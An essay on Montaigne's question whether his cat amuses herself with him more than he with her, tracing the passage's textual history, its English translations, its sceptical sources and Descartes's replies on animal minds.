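# Montaigne's cat: who is playing with whom, and what we can know of animal minds

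## The sentence and its place in the Essays

Michel de Montaigne (1533–1592) was a French magistrate who wrote the *Essays*, a large collection of prose pieces on whatever interested him, most of all himself. The title means "trials" or "attempts", and the modern essay takes its name from it. Montaigne sat in Bordeaux's high court, gave up the post in his late thirties to live among his books on his family estate near the city, and later served as the city's mayor. The first two books came out in 1580 and, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Michel de Montaigne (1533-1592)*, were an immediate success in France.

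The sentence about the cat comes from the *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, the twelfth chapter of Book II and by far the longest in the *Essays*. ("Apology" has its old sense of a defence.) Montaigne asks who knows whether his cat passes her time with him more than he does with her. Philosophers have quoted the question ever since, often to ask whether anyone can know what an animal's experience is like. Montaigne's own doubt is narrower and odder, because he takes it for granted that the cat is amusing herself and wonders which of the two is the other's pastime.

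### Defending Sebond by attacking his judges

Raymond Sebond, in Catalan Ramon Sibiuda, taught medicine, philosophy and theology at Toulouse and died in 1436. His *Theologia naturalis* is a work of natural theology, the attempt to learn about God by reasoning from the created world. Sebond treated nature as a second book of revelation beside the Bible, and thought that human reason could use it to establish all the articles of the Christian faith. Montaigne knew little about Sebond and took him for a Spaniard who had practised medicine some two hundred years earlier. When he asked the scholar Adrien Turnèbe about the book, Turnèbe guessed that it was an extract from Thomas Aquinas.

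Montaigne got the book from his father, who had received it as a present from a learned guest, Pierre Bunel. Luther's teaching was spreading at the time, and Bunel recommended the book as useful reading for that reason. Shortly before his death, the father found it again under a heap of papers and told his son to translate it into French. Montaigne writes that he happened to have nothing else to do and could not refuse "the best father that ever was". The translation appeared in Paris in 1569, after his father had died.

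In the Apology Montaigne answers two complaints about Sebond. The first came from pious readers, who objected that Christians should not rest their belief on human reason, since belief comes from faith and God's grace. Montaigne answers them gently. He agrees that only faith can grasp the mysteries of religion, but he thinks reason has no nobler use than serving faith. In his view, faith makes Sebond's arguments firmer than they would be alone, and they can then help a beginner start toward religious knowledge. Montaigne says he knows a man of authority whom they brought back from unbelief.

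Other readers said that Sebond's arguments were weak, and Montaigne answers them in a different tone. These critics want to fight religion with purely human weapons, and he means to take those weapons away and "crush and spurn under foot pride and human arrogance". Roughly, he reasons that calling Sebond's arguments weak implies that somebody has stronger ones. He therefore asks whether anybody does, and then whether human beings can reach certainty about anything by argument. If they cannot, the complaint against Sebond applies to all reasoning, including the critics' own.

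This defence has an obvious weakness. Sebond set out to prove the faith by reason, and if reason is too feeble to judge his proofs, it is presumably too feeble to supply them. Montaigne partly protects himself from this objection by saying that the arguments need faith to support them. Even so, he spends most of the chapter attacking reason, and does not mention Sebond for long stretches.

Montaigne introduces the animals by challenging man to explain, by his own reason, what his supposed advantages over other creatures rest on. He proposes to consider "man alone, without foreign assistance", meaning without divine grace. He starts with the sky, asking who persuaded this creature, who is not even master of himself, that the heavens turn and the sea moves for his convenience. If man holds the office of sole admirer and accountant of the universe, Montaigne asks to see his commission. Man decays,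 unlike the stars, which by the astrology of the day also govern his moods and his kingdoms.

Montaigne then turns to presumption, which he calls "our natural and original disease", a phrase that would remind a Christian reader of original sin. In his account, man lives in the mud, in the lowest storey of the universe, and imagines himself above the moon. The same vanity leads him to separate himself from the other animals, his "fellows and companions", and to assign each whatever share of mental powers he thinks fit. Montaigne asks how man knows the secret, internal motions of animals, and what comparison between them and us leads him to conclude that they are stupid.

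The cat comes next. Montaigne then turns to Plato's golden age, when people talked with the beasts and learned from them, and suggests that the failure of understanding between animals and ourselves may be as much our fault as theirs. He goes on to bees, swallows and spiders, whose behaviour seems to show judgement. Some pages later he says that he wants to put man back into the crowd, "neither above, nor below the rest".

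### Three sentences in French and English

The 1595 edition, the first to include the passage about the cat, has three sentences about her. The table gives them clause by clause, with a close modern translation and the two classic English ones. John Florio, a language teacher in London, published his translation in 1603. The poet Charles Cotton's followed in 1685, or strictly 1686, the date on the second volume of its first edition, *Essays of Michael, seigneur de Montaigne in three books*. The table quotes Cotton from a 1743 printing of Montaigne's *Apology for Raimond de Sebonde*.

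| French, 1595 | Close rendering | Florio | Cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quand je me jouë à ma chatte, | When I play with my cat, | When I am playing with my Cat, | When I play with my Cat, |
| qui sçait si elle passe son temps de moy | who knows whether she passes her time with me | who knowes whether she have more sporte in dallying with me, | who knows whether I do not make her more Sport, |
| plus que je ne fay d'elle? | more than I do with her? | then I have in gaming with hir? | than she makes me? |
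| Nous nous entretenons de singeries reciproques. | We keep each other amused with monkey-tricks on both sides. | We entertaine one another with mutuall apish trickes, | We mutually divert one another with our Play. |
| Si j'ay mon heure de commencer ou de refuser, | If I have my time for beginning or refusing, | If I have my houre to begin or to refuse, | If I have my Hour to begin, or to refuse, |
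| aussi a elle la sienne. | she has hers too. | so hath she hirs. | she also has hers. |

The English "passes her time with me" is too weak a translation of *passe son temps de moy*, since two people can pass the time together in silence. The French *de* marks the source of the amusement, so to pass one's time *de* somebody is to get one's entertainment from them, to have them as a pastime. Montaigne asks whether the cat does this *more* than he does. Both may well be entertained, but he cannot tell which of them is more so. A common modern paraphrase ("how do I know that she is not playing with me?") drops the comparison and leaves a yes-or-no question about the cat.

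Edward Topsell, an English clergyman who compiled a book of beasts a few years after Florio's translation, took for granted, as people ordinarily did, that the person was the one playing. The Folger Shakespeare Library quotes him calling play with a cat "an idle mans pastime", which he disapproved of because he thought people who love animals too much have less charity left for other people.

*Singeries*, from *singe* (monkey), can mean antics, grimaces or mimicry. Montaigne applies the word to the man as much as to the cat. The plain sense of *nous nous entretenons* is that the two keep each other busy. The phrase may also hint at conversation, since *s'entretenir* can mean to converse and Montaigne is writing about communication between people and beasts within a few lines, but that is an overtone at most.

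Montaigne uses *heure*, the hour or the moment, to describe something anyone with a cat has seen. Sometimes he starts the game and sometimes he refuses to play, and the cat does the same. *Refuser* is a strong word here, because a toy that fails to work has not refused. Montaigne therefore gives the cat some say in whether they play at all, and he bases this on her behavior, without guessing what the game feels like to her.

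Florio keeps the monkeys and the order of the question, with the cat first, but he splits Montaigne's single idiom into two verbs. The cat is "dallying", which in 1603 could mean trifling or flirting, and the man is "gaming". This is lively, but it slightly spoils the symmetry of the French, in which cat and man do the same thing to each other. Florio also changes the setting. A few lines later, Montaigne remarks that it is no wonder we fail to understand animals when we cannot understand Basques or Troglodytes, and Florio replaces these peoples with the Cornish, the Welsh and the Irish.

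Cotton's translation is smoother but loses more. The monkeys are gone, and "we mutually divert one another with our Play" could describe two people. In the French, the cat is the subject and amuses herself with Montaigne, whereas Cotton makes the man the subject, who supplies her with sport. The comparison survives, and so does the joke at the man's expense, which is perhaps sharper because to make somebody sport can also mean to be laughed at. Neither translator uses the word "pastime", the closest English to what Montaigne wrote. Cotton's friend Izaak Walton had retold the passage in *The Compleat Angler* before Cotton translated it.

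### When the cat came in

Neither the cat nor Plato's golden age appears in the first edition of the *Essays*, the book that made Montaigne's name. Two scholars in Bordeaux, Reinhold Dezeimeris and Henri Barckhausen, reprinted that edition in 1873 as *Essais de Michel de Montaigne*. In its version of the paragraph, Montaigne asks what comparison leads man to call the animals stupid, then goes straight on to ask why the defect that prevents communication should not be ours as much as theirs.

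The two editors also noted the changes in the editions of 1582 and 1587. In this paragraph they found one small addition, a remark that some people, including Apollonius of Tyana, have boasted of understanding the beasts. Montaigne therefore revised the paragraph within a few years of publishing it but did not mention his cat, either because he had not thought of it or because he had decided against it.

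In 1588 the Paris publisher Abel L'Angelier published a much larger edition of the Essays, with a third book and some six hundred additions to the first two. Montaigne then wrote in the margins of a copy until he died four years later. This volume, known as the Bordeaux copy and now in that city's library, holds about 1,300 handwritten notes, from single words to passages that nearly fill the white space on a page. Marie de Gournay, a young admirer whom he called his adoptive daughter, edited the posthumous edition of 1595. Her text mostly agrees with the Bordeaux copy but differs from it in many places. The usual explanation is that she worked from another annotated copy, since lost.

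The three sentences about the cat do not all come from the same stage of the text. Pierre Villey's edition, the standard one for much of the twentieth century, uses letters to distinguish what Montaigne published in 1580, what he added in 1588 and what he wrote afterwards. The cat question carries the letter for the last of these. It is a marginal note in the Bordeaux copy, which dates it to between 1588 and 1592, when Montaigne was in his late fifties. In that note he goes directly from the cat to Plato. The other two sentences, about the monkey-tricks and the hour for beginning or refusing, first appear in Gournay's edition of 1595. ARTFL's *Montaigne Exemplaire Images*, an online set of photographs with transcriptions of the notes, shows the handwriting.

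Montaigne probably wrote the two extra sentences. Gournay maintained that her additions came from his final revisions, and a second annotated copy would account for them. But no manuscript of these two sentences survives, so, unlike the question, they rest on her word. Florio and Cotton both translated them, because the editions of their time descended from Gournay's. Jacques-André Naigeon, who first printed the *Essays* from the Bordeaux copy, boasted in his notice to the Montaigne of 1802 that his edition made all earlier ones useless to the curious. He was wrong at least about the cat, because the Bordeaux copy has the question but not the two sentences describing the game.

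The question's late date helps explain its role, because the argument had stood for years without it. In 1580 Montaigne had already attacked human presumption, asked how man can see into the "secret and internal motions" of animals, and suggested that humans and animals misunderstand each other. But this part of the chapter discussed only kinds of animals, such as bees, swallows and dogs. The question adds a particular animal, his own cat, and places him in the room with her. Up to this point he has been questioning "man" in the third person, and with *je* he includes himself in the criticism.

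The cat also introduces a different doubt. The question about secret motions concerns what an observer can know of an animal's mind, and it was in the text from the start. The sentence about the cat, which Montaigne added in the margin some ten years later, concerns rank, since a man who supposes that he keeps a cat for his amusement may be the one amusing the cat. In the finished text the two doubts stand a line apart, and "who knows" sounds like a continuation of "how does he know", which helps explain why later readers used the cat to illustrate the older question. The two sentences from 1595 work against that reading, because they describe the cat starting or declining a game, which anybody in the room could have watched.

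## How the question works as an argument

Before and after the passage about his cat, Montaigne asks about the inner motions of animals and about whose fault it is that humans and animals fail to communicate. These questions belong to one argument, which can be called the parity argument because it relies on the idea that the failure is equal on both sides. Montaigne never lists its steps, but they are roughly as follows.

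1. We call animals stupid and rank ourselves above them for that reason.
2. To know that they are stupid, we would need either to know their inner motions or to have a sound comparison between their minds and ours.
3. We do not know their inner motions.
4. The obvious comparison is that animals cannot communicate with us. But we cannot communicate with them either, and we understand them no better than they understand us.
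5. If this failure proved stupidity, animals could judge us stupid on the same evidence.
6. We would reject that verdict on ourselves, so we have no right to pass it on them, and the ranking has no support.

In the fifth step, Montaigne writes provocatively that, by the same reason, animals "may think us to be beasts as we think them". A philosopher who denies that animals think would object, but this does little to weaken the argument. If failing to understand a creature shows that it is stupid, then a visitor from the moon who failed to understand the philosopher could conclude that he is stupid.

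### Basques, Troglodytes and cats

Montaigne says it is no great wonder that we do not understand animals, since we do not understand Basques or Troglodytes either. The Basques lived in the south-west, not very far from his estate, and spoke a language unrelated to French. The Troglodytes were cave-dwellers who, according to ancient writers, lived in Africa. A Frenchman who cannot follow two Basques talking learns that he does not speak Basque, but he learns nothing about their intelligence.

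Montaigne returns to the point some pages later, recalling men who had arrived by sea from distant countries. He asks which of his countrymen did not take them for brutes, because they knew neither French nor the French way of bowing. *Plan de l'Apologie de Raymond Sebond* (2022), an outline of the chapter in French, notes that he here connects his argument against setting man above the animals with his argument in "Of Cannibals" against setting one's own people above foreigners.

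The example is limited because other people speak Basque and can confirm that the Basques were saying something, while nobody can translate for cats. The comparison therefore shows that our failure to understand animals is no evidence that they are stupid, but it cannot show that there was anything to understand. Montaigne's argument is stronger when he points out that we have some tolerable idea of what animals mean, and they have about as much of what we mean, since they caress us, threaten us and beg from us, and we do the same to them.

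A critic might reply that the two sides are unequal, because people catch and tame animals and put them to work. Montaigne answers that people have the same advantage over one another, and gives slavery as his example. Few readers would take a master's power over a slave as proof that the master is a higher kind of creature.

The argument supports only a modest conclusion. A man who ranks himself above his cat because he cannot understand her must drop the ranking or find another reason for it. It does not follow that she is his equal, just as two people who have never seen each other's accounts are not necessarily equally rich. It does not follow that she is in charge, either. Montaigne comes closest to saying so in a story about the Greek philosopher Diogenes, whose relatives wanted to buy him out of slavery. Diogenes called them fools, because the man who kept and fed him was really *his*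 servant. Montaigne adds that people who keep animals serve them more than the animals serve their keepers. This is a good joke, but feeding an animal does not prove that it is in charge, since jailers also feed their prisoners.

In his question about the cat, Montaigne assumes that she has a pastime, which the parity argument does not justify. If he had thought animals were wholly closed to us, he would have asked whether she was playing at all. The *Plan de l'Apologie de Raymond Sebond* gives the cat her own heading, the reversal of the point of view, and identifies Montaigne's target there as the belief that other creatures exist for our purposes. That reading fits the sentence well, but Montaigne still needs a reason to think the cat can be amused, and he gives one in the rule he states a few pages later.

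### Like effects, like faculties

Montaigne writes that "we ought from like effects to conclude like faculties", and adds that more impressive work points to a stronger mind. He directs this rule at people who attribute animal skill to instinct. They say that nature compels a swallow to choose a sheltered corner, bring water and then clay, and line the nest with moss. Montaigne replies that when we do comparable things we use judgement and feel no such compulsion, so we have no reason to imagine it in the bird.

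Montaigne also argues that animals would not be inferior to us even if instinct explained all their skills. Nature would then be their infallible teacher, while we have to learn our skills by chance and effort, and he thinks it more honourable to be taught by nature. If he is right, his opponents can't use "instinct" to belittle animals, but it doesn't follow that swallows reason.

His first example is a fox. The people of Thrace, he says, send one ahead of them when they want to cross a frozen river. She puts her ear to the ice, listens for the current, and goes forward or back according to how near it sounds. Montaigne supposes that she reasons as we would: what makes a noise is moving, what moves is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and what is liquid gives way. He calls the idea that sharp hearing alone explains her behavior a chimera.

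Montaigne took the story and the chain of reasoning from Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium*, a Greek dialogue on the cleverness of animals that Harold Cherniss and William Helmbold translated in 1957.

The better-known example is a dog that ancient writers credit to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC. The dog is following his master, or some prey, and comes to a place where three roads meet. He sniffs at one road and finds no scent, sniffs at another and finds none, and then runs down the remaining road without sniffing. Logicians call the pattern a disjunctive syllogism:

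*A or B or C; not A; not B; therefore C.*

The argument depends on the dog taking the last road without sniffing it, since he would not need logic if he used his nose. Chrysippus generally thought poorly of animals, and Montaigne enjoys showing him "forced to confess" that the dog reasons. Montaigne then asks whether it is not just as good for the dog to know how to reason this way by himself as to have learned it from Trapezuntius (George of Trebizond), a fifteenth-century scholar who wrote a handbook of logic.

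Plutarch tells of the same dog directly after the fox, but his speaker rejects the syllogism as "false and fraudulent". He says the dog learns which way the animal went from its tracks and scent, without using disjunctive propositions. He still thinks dogs are intelligent, but finds better evidence in how they guard their masters and carry out their duties. Montaigne left this objection out, though he almost certainly knew it, since the two stories are side by side in Plutarch.

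The objection is serious for his rule, because it shows that the same action can come from different causes. A dog who reasons and a dog with a good nose may both take the right road. Plutarch's speaker doesn't raise the objection against the fox, but it applies there too, since a fox who simply shied away from the sound of water would also stop at thin ice. Similar effects are some evidence of similar faculties, but each simpler explanation that fits weakens that evidence. Montaigne's own observations hold up rather better than his borrowed ones. He had seen dogs leading blind men leave a smooth path beside a ditch for a worse one, to keep their masters away from the edge. The dog had enough room for himself on the smooth path, so his own convenience doesn't explain the choice. Training might explain it, though Montaigne takes the ability to learn such a task as a further sign of reason.

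### Praying elephants

The two arguments look incompatible because Montaigne denies in one that we can know what goes on in animals' minds, yet tells us in the other what a fox is thinking.

One way to reconcile Montaigne's arguments is to read them as a trap for his opponent. If behaviour is good evidence of what goes on in a mind, the fox and the dog have a claim to reason; if it is not, nobody has grounds for calling them stupid. Either conclusion undermines human presumption, so Montaigne need not choose between them. This reading fits his aim of disarming Sebond's critics, but it would leave him with no view of his own about animals.

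Montaigne does state a view, however, in which each of the two arguments applies to different qualities of animals. Some of their qualities are like ours, and from these "we may, by comparison, draw some conjecture". He asks what we can know at all about the qualities they don't share with us.

Montaigne uses elephants as an illustration. He reports that after washing several times, they raise their trunks like arms, fix their eyes on the rising sun, and stand for a long while as if in meditation, at set hours and without being taught. He concludes that we may say elephants have some share in religion. Other animals show no such signs, but we cannot conclude that they have no religion, because we cannot judge what is hidden from us. He adds a story from the Stoic Cleanthes, who saw ants carry a dead ant to another nest, confer with the ants there, and hand over the body in return for a worm.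 Cleanthes could interpret the scene because it looked like a ransom.

This removes the contradiction, provided that "conjecture" means only a guess. We cannot observe the fox's thoughts, but we can guess at them, and our guesses are better when she behaves as we do.

The division is still lopsided, because a resemblance counts in an animal's favour but the lack of one never counts against it. No observation could therefore show that an animal lacked religion, or anything else. Nor does Montaigne always keep to the division. He also describes marvels with no human counterpart, such as the remora, a small fish that was supposed to stop a ship by fastening on to it, and suggests that they imply "some more excellent faculty in them unknown to us". By his own account, he should not have known what to make of them. Calling the faculty "unknown" partly reduces the inconsistency, since he claims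 that it exists without claiming to know what it is like.

Montaigne can conjecture that his cat plays because she begins or refuses a game, as he does. He evidently thinks this conjecture safe enough to leave undefended. His "who knows" is about whether she gets more out of the game than he does, since their behavior gives no way to compare their amusement.

### What Montaigne took from the ancients

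Much of the argument's method comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, we know almost nothing about his life, but his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is the fullest account we have of Pyrrhonism. In the *Outlines*, Sextus describes Pyrrhonism as an ability to set opposing claims against each other until they seem equally credible. The sceptic then suspends judgement, neither affirming nor denying, and finds that peace of mind follows.

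Sextus gives ten "modes", or standard ways of reaching this state, and the first concerns animals. In the English version in Project Gutenberg's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he argues that animals have different sense organs, so the same things presumably appear different to them. Sea-water, for instance, is pleasant to fish and poisonous to people. We cannot settle whose impression is correct, because we are a party to the dispute and need a judge ourselves. He concludes that we can say how a thing appears to us, but not what it is by nature.

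In this passage, Sextus suggests that animals with long, slanting pupils, such as goats and cats, probably see things differently from animals with round ones. He is asking how the world appears to a cat, which is much closer to what later philosophers have looked for in Montaigne's cat than anything Montaigne says about her.

Sextus then adds a comparison between people and dogs, which he calls superfluous, to ridicule the "Dogmatics", the philosophers who claim to have found the truth. He takes the Stoics' own account of reason and shows that a dog meets it. The dog seeks what is good for it and avoids the whip, and it has an art, hunting. It has justice, because it gives everyone their due by welcoming the household and driving off strangers. It rests an injured foot, as a doctor would advise, and uses logic at the crossroads. Sextus also remarks that the talk of foreigners sounds to us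 like a single noise, so animals may well converse without our understanding them. Montaigne uses the Basques to make the same point.

Sextus wanted to show that animals are as trustworthy as we are about how things appear, and he ended by suspending judgement about the things themselves. Montaigne uses the same material to argue against ranking humans above other animals. Raga Rosaleny (2012), in *Inteligencia y virtud corporales*, regards this as Montaigne's main departure from the ancient sceptics, because the attack on man's central place in the world becomes the main point of the argument.

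Montaigne took most of his individual animals from Plutarch and other ancient collectors. The speakers in Plutarch's *De sollertia animalium* agreed the day before that all animals have some share of reason, and now debate whether land or sea animals have more of it. They know they are performing. One describes elephants throwing material into a pit so that a trapped companion can climb out. Another replies that the tale is wonderfully far-fetched, but that they must believe it like a royal decree because it comes from the books of King Juba. Montaigne repeats the story, and Juba's name, without the joke. Raga Rosaleny calls this a "methodical credulity", because a sceptic who trusts no standard for telling the ordinary from the marvellous has no grounds for rejecting the marvels. The defence is ingenious, but it would equally oblige Montaigne to believe stories in which animals behave like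 idiots, and he does not look for those.

### What Montaigne believed

Renaissance writers seldom discussed animal intelligence at length. Badescu (2025), in *L'animal chez Michel de Montaigne*, calls the Apology a surprising exception. Scholars disagree about how much of the Apology Montaigne meant.

Some readers take Montaigne for a Pyrrhonist. Neat-Ward (2021), in *Caring for Animals in Early Modern France, 1550-1750*, traces this reading through Villey and Richard Popkin, a historian of scepticism who thought that Montaigne wrote the Apology in a "Pyrrhonian crisis" brought on by reading Sextus. Montaigne's borrowings from Sextus support this reading, and so does his use of questions. He says in the same chapter that scepticism is safest as a question, and gives his own as "What do I know?" He also writes about the cat in a question, which the philosopher Nigel Warburton finds typical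 of him. A Pyrrhonist could even allow that the cat plays. Sextus grants that honey appears sweet and doubts only claims about its real nature, and a cat with a piece of string certainly appears to be playing.

The rule about like effects is harder to reconcile with Pyrrhonism. A Pyrrhonist may argue for animal reason to balance the usual case against it, but he should then suspend judgment. Montaigne says that we "ought" to draw his conclusion and calls the alternative a chimera. Neat-Ward offers a milder reading, in which Montaigne speculates about animals from their gestures and lets readers draw their own conclusions. This fits his phrase "some conjecture" much better than it fits "ought". She also takes him to be asking whether the cat experiences the game as play at all, a doubt his sentence doesn't express.

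Other readers put religion first. The evidence is Montaigne's stated aim of crushing human pride, which he backs with the biblical warning that God resists the proud. On this reading, he uses the animals to humble people. Neat-Ward cites Craig Brush, who thinks the pages on animals only introduce themes that Montaigne treats more seriously later. *Montaigne et la sociabilité des Cannibales* (2021) likewise presents the animals as his means of attacking human rationality.

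That explains why the animals are in the chapter, but not why there are so many, or why Montaigne praises their friendship and good sense when their mere existence would have been humbling enough. The Apology's examples of clever animals also count against Sebond, the man Montaigne is defending, who held that reason sets us above the animals and is a mark of God's favour.

The remaining possibility is that Montaigne thought animals really do reason. He says he "usually" maintains one of his boldest claims, that some men differ more from each other than a man differs from a beast, and he says much the same in another chapter, "Of the Inequality That Is Between Us". Melehy (2006), in *Montaigne and Ethics*, concludes from these passages that Montaigne places people and animals on a single scale, where they differ in degree. He connects them with "Of Cruelty", the chapter just before the Apology,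 where Montaigne describes his distress at seeing a chicken killed. Gontier (2016), in *Montaigne on Animals*, also stresses the natural kinship Montaigne saw between people and animals, while allowing that Montaigne doubted our knowledge of animals' inner impulses.

The stories Montaigne tells alongside the claim weaken this reading. In the same pages, an elephant courts a girl who sells herbs, and a dragon falls in love. If Montaigne had been making a serious case, he might have chosen his evidence more carefully. Melehy also concedes that in the line about men and beasts, Montaigne is more interested in the differences among people than in what they share with animals.

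Still, there is better evidence that Montaigne believed animals think than that he believed any particular story about them. He expresses the belief outside the Apology, where he isn't defending Sebond, and supports it with his own observations of dogs. His religious purpose and his borrowings from Sextus explain why he argued the case at such length, but neither is a reason to think him insincere. He probably believed that animals think, had no settled opinion about how much, and was willing to use stories he would not have sworn to. He admits as much about the exotic ones, remarking that anyone who watched the animals living among us would find things just as wonderful as those we collect from distant countries and ages.

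## Answers from Descartes to Derrida

Izaak Walton used Montaigne's cat to defend fishing. In *The Complete Angler*, a traveller tells an angler that serious men pity anglers and cheerful men scoff at them. The angler answers with the cat, which he credits to a "wittie French-man". The passage is in the first edition, of 1653, and the words "mutuall apish tricks" suggest that Walton had been reading Florio's translation of Montaigne.

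Walton adds a garter for the two to play with. His Montaigne is sure that cats talk and reason with one another, and suspects that this one laughs at him for amusing her and "pities mee for understanding her no better". The real Montaigne wrote only that animals may think us beasts, as we think them. In Walton's later, revised *Compleat Angler*, the cat pities the man for being "no wiser than to play with her", which is funnier but has less to do with misunderstanding. Both versions keep Montaigne's doubt about whether he was amusing himself with the cat or she with him.

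René Descartes (1596–1650) argued against Montaigne by name over whether animals think at all. In that argument he never mentions the cat or asks who is amusing whom.

### Two tests for a mind

Descartes held that bodily mechanism can explain everything an animal does, without any need for thought. This doctrine is usually known as the animal-machine. He set it out in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he imagines machines that look like living things. He says nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but people could recognize a machine in human shape either by how it talked or by what it could not do.

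*Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* separates his rough statement of the language test from a more careful one. The rough statement is that a machine could never use words to declare its thoughts. But Descartes sees that a machine might well produce words, for instance by crying out that it hurts when somebody touches it in a certain place. To pass the careful version, a machine would therefore have to arrange its words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even very dull people can.

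Descartes's other test is general competence. A machine might do some things better than we do, but he expects it to fail at others. He thinks reason is a tool that works in any situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could in practice have enough organs to handle every situation in life.

He then applies both tests to animals. Parrots and magpies, he says, can pronounce words but cannot talk about what they are saying. Montaigne had argued that where animals' work surpasses ours, their faculties must too. Descartes replies that if a swallow built well because it was intelligent, it ought to be more intelligent than we are and do everything else better too. Since it does one thing superbly and most things not at all, he compares it to a clock, which keeps time better than any person and can do nothing else.

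This reply handles the example of the swallow well, but it works less well for the dogs Montaigne had watched steering their blind masters away from a ditch. Descartes would have to say that training had prepared the dogs for each case, and the more varied the cases, the less mechanical their behaviour seems.

Descartes concludes that animals have no reason at all, not merely less than we do. He argues that speaking takes very little reason, since even the stupidest child can do it. Animals of the same kind vary in ability as people do, so if animals had any reason, the best monkey or parrot should be able to talk at least as well as that child. The weak point is his assumption that speech needs only a little general reason. It may also need a special gift that people have and monkeys lack, as swallows have one for building. If so, we can infer from a monkey's silence that it lacks this gift,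 but not how much else it understands.

### The letter to Newcastle

Descartes responded to Montaigne in a letter of 23 November 1646 to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, an exiled English royalist and noted trainer of horses. In the version printed in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), he says he cannot agree with "Montaigne and others who attribute understanding or thought to lower animals". He doesn't rely on the belief that people have absolute dominion over the animals, because he concedes that some animals are stronger than we are and some may be cunning enough to deceive the shrewdest of us. Much of what Montaigne said against human presumption therefore doesn't affect his argument.

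Descartes uses human behaviour to attack the rule that like effects imply like faculties. Montaigne had argued that we use judgement when we do what animals do, so we should suppose that they use it too. Descartes answers that we often don't. We walk and eat without thinking about it, and when we fall we put out our hands to protect our heads even if we have resolved not to. He has heard that sleepwalkers swim across rivers in which they would drown if awake. If so much human behaviour needs no thought, similar behaviour in an animal is poor evidence that it thinks. This is a stronger objection than Plutarch's about the dog at the crossroads, because it denies Montaigne's premise about humans.

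Descartes therefore looks for something people do that could not happen without thought, and finds it in a certain use of signs. The signs must be relevant to whatever has come up, and they must not express a passion, such as fear, hope or joy. He includes signs other than words so that deaf people count. The requirement of relevance excludes parrots but not the mad, who talk about particular things even when they talk unreasonably.

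The condition about passions excludes tricks as well as cries. Montaigne had taken talking birds' readiness to learn as evidence of reason within. Descartes replies that a magpie taught to greet its mistress is only expressing its hope of food, because it has always got a titbit for saying the greeting. He likewise attributes what dogs, horses and monkeys learn to their fear, hope or joy. Descartes can accept that people mostly talk out of passion too, and that a hungry man who asks for bread is not so different from the magpie, because he doesn't need all human talk to be dispassionate. The same man can also remark that the bread is cheaper in the next village, and Descartes says that nobody has ever known an animal to tell another anything of the kind.

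Montaigne had used deaf people's signs for the opposite purpose. In the Apology he writes that mutes argue and tell stories by signs, and that he has seen some who could make themselves understood perfectly. Lovers quarrel and make up with their eyes, and people use their hands to beg, promise, threaten and send others away. He concludes that a creature needs no voice to have a language, and that animals may converse by their movements. Descartes also notes that deaf people invent signs for their thoughts, but he contrasts them with magpies, which can pronounce words but never use them to express thoughts. He infers that animals must lack the thoughts. Montaigne is right that language doesn't depend on the voice, but his description helps Descartes, because he had not seen animals argue or tell stories.

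Descartes also has an answer to Montaigne's comparison with the Basques. He denies that animals may be talking in a language we cannot follow. Dogs and some other animals show us their fear or joy, he says, so if they had thoughts they would show us those too. Montaigne had also observed that animals make themselves understood by us, but he took this as evidence that humans and animals understand each other about equally well. Descartes takes it to show that animals can communicate with us but convey only passions. Yet a creature might be able to show anger to another species and still have thoughts that it could share only with its own, or with nobody.

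Montaigne claimed that some people differ more from each other than a man differs from a beast. Descartes, who attributes this claim to both Montaigne and his follower Pierre Charron, answers it with a rule about signs. He says that even the most imperfect human being can use signs to express thoughts, and that no animal is perfect enough to do so. This would put a gap between humans and animals on the single scale where Montaigne seems to have placed both. Newborn babies are an obvious exception to the rule. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, notes that Descartes allowed infants some thought, so his argument must strictly be about creatures that neither speak nor can learn to speak.

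Descartes again compares animals to clocks, citing swallows arriving in spring, bees at work and cranes flying in formation. He adds that dogs and cats scratch the earth to bury their excrement but hardly ever bury it, which he takes as proof that they act by instinct. Many cat owners will doubt the observation. His reasoning is sounder, since an animal that scratches without burying anything probably isn't thinking about burying.

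Finally, Descartes says the most anyone can argue is that, since animals' organs are much like ours, they may have some thought of the same sort as ours but far less perfect. This argument is close to Montaigne's rule that we may draw "some conjecture" from what animals have in common with us. Descartes replies that if animals thought as we do, they would also have immortal souls. He sees no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all, and he thinks oysters and sponges are too imperfect for it to be credible.

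This is the weakest argument in the letter. Descartes argues against the claim that animals think *as we do*, but the conjecture was that they have a lesser kind of thought. His argument also depends on the premise that whatever thinks has an immortal soul, which a reader may reject. And we have reason to attribute thought to some animals and not others, because a dog does many things that look like thinking and a sponge does none. Descartes evidently sees some such difference himself, since he chose sponges as his example.

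### What Descartes could not prove

Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who admired much of Descartes's work, disliked this part of it, and Descartes defended himself in a letter of 5 February 1649. He calls the belief that animals think the prejudice we have held longest, and is certain that nobody can prove it true. But he adds that nobody can prove it false either, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". Montaigne had asked seventy years earlier how man could know the secret, internal motions of animals, and Descartes concedes that, strictly, man cannot. We can use the word opacity for this limit on what an observer can learn about another creature's mind from its behaviour and body.

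Descartes then asks what is most probable, whereas a Pyrrhonist would treat the two sides as equally strong and suspend judgement. He finds one argument for animal thought, that creatures with eyes and ears like ours probably have sensations like ours, and since our sensations include thought, theirs may too. He sets several others against it. Worms and caterpillars are more likely to be machines than to have immortal souls. The human body moves violently in convulsions with no help from the mind. People can build automata, so nature can presumably build better ones. His main argument is still that no animal has ever used real speech, "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body".

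With this admission, Descartes gives up the flat statement of the *Discourse* that animals have no reason at all. He now claims only that this is probable, though he remains very confident of it. In the parity argument, Montaigne had asked by what comparison between animals and ourselves we conclude that they are stupid. Descartes grants that we cannot see into animals' minds but still offers a comparison, the flexible use of signs. A defender of Montaigne therefore has to explain why that comparison is a bad one, and can no longer just point out that animals' minds are hidden.

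On Cottingham's reading, Descartes's view allows that a cat can be amused by a game without reflecting that she is amused. Descartes held that animals are machines without thought, language or self-consciousness, but Cottingham finds no evidence that he denied them all feeling. In his letters Descartes writes of the magpie's hope and the dog's joy, and he tells More that he does not deny animals sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. Cottingham argues that the popular view that Descartes thought animals felt nothing confuses several claims.

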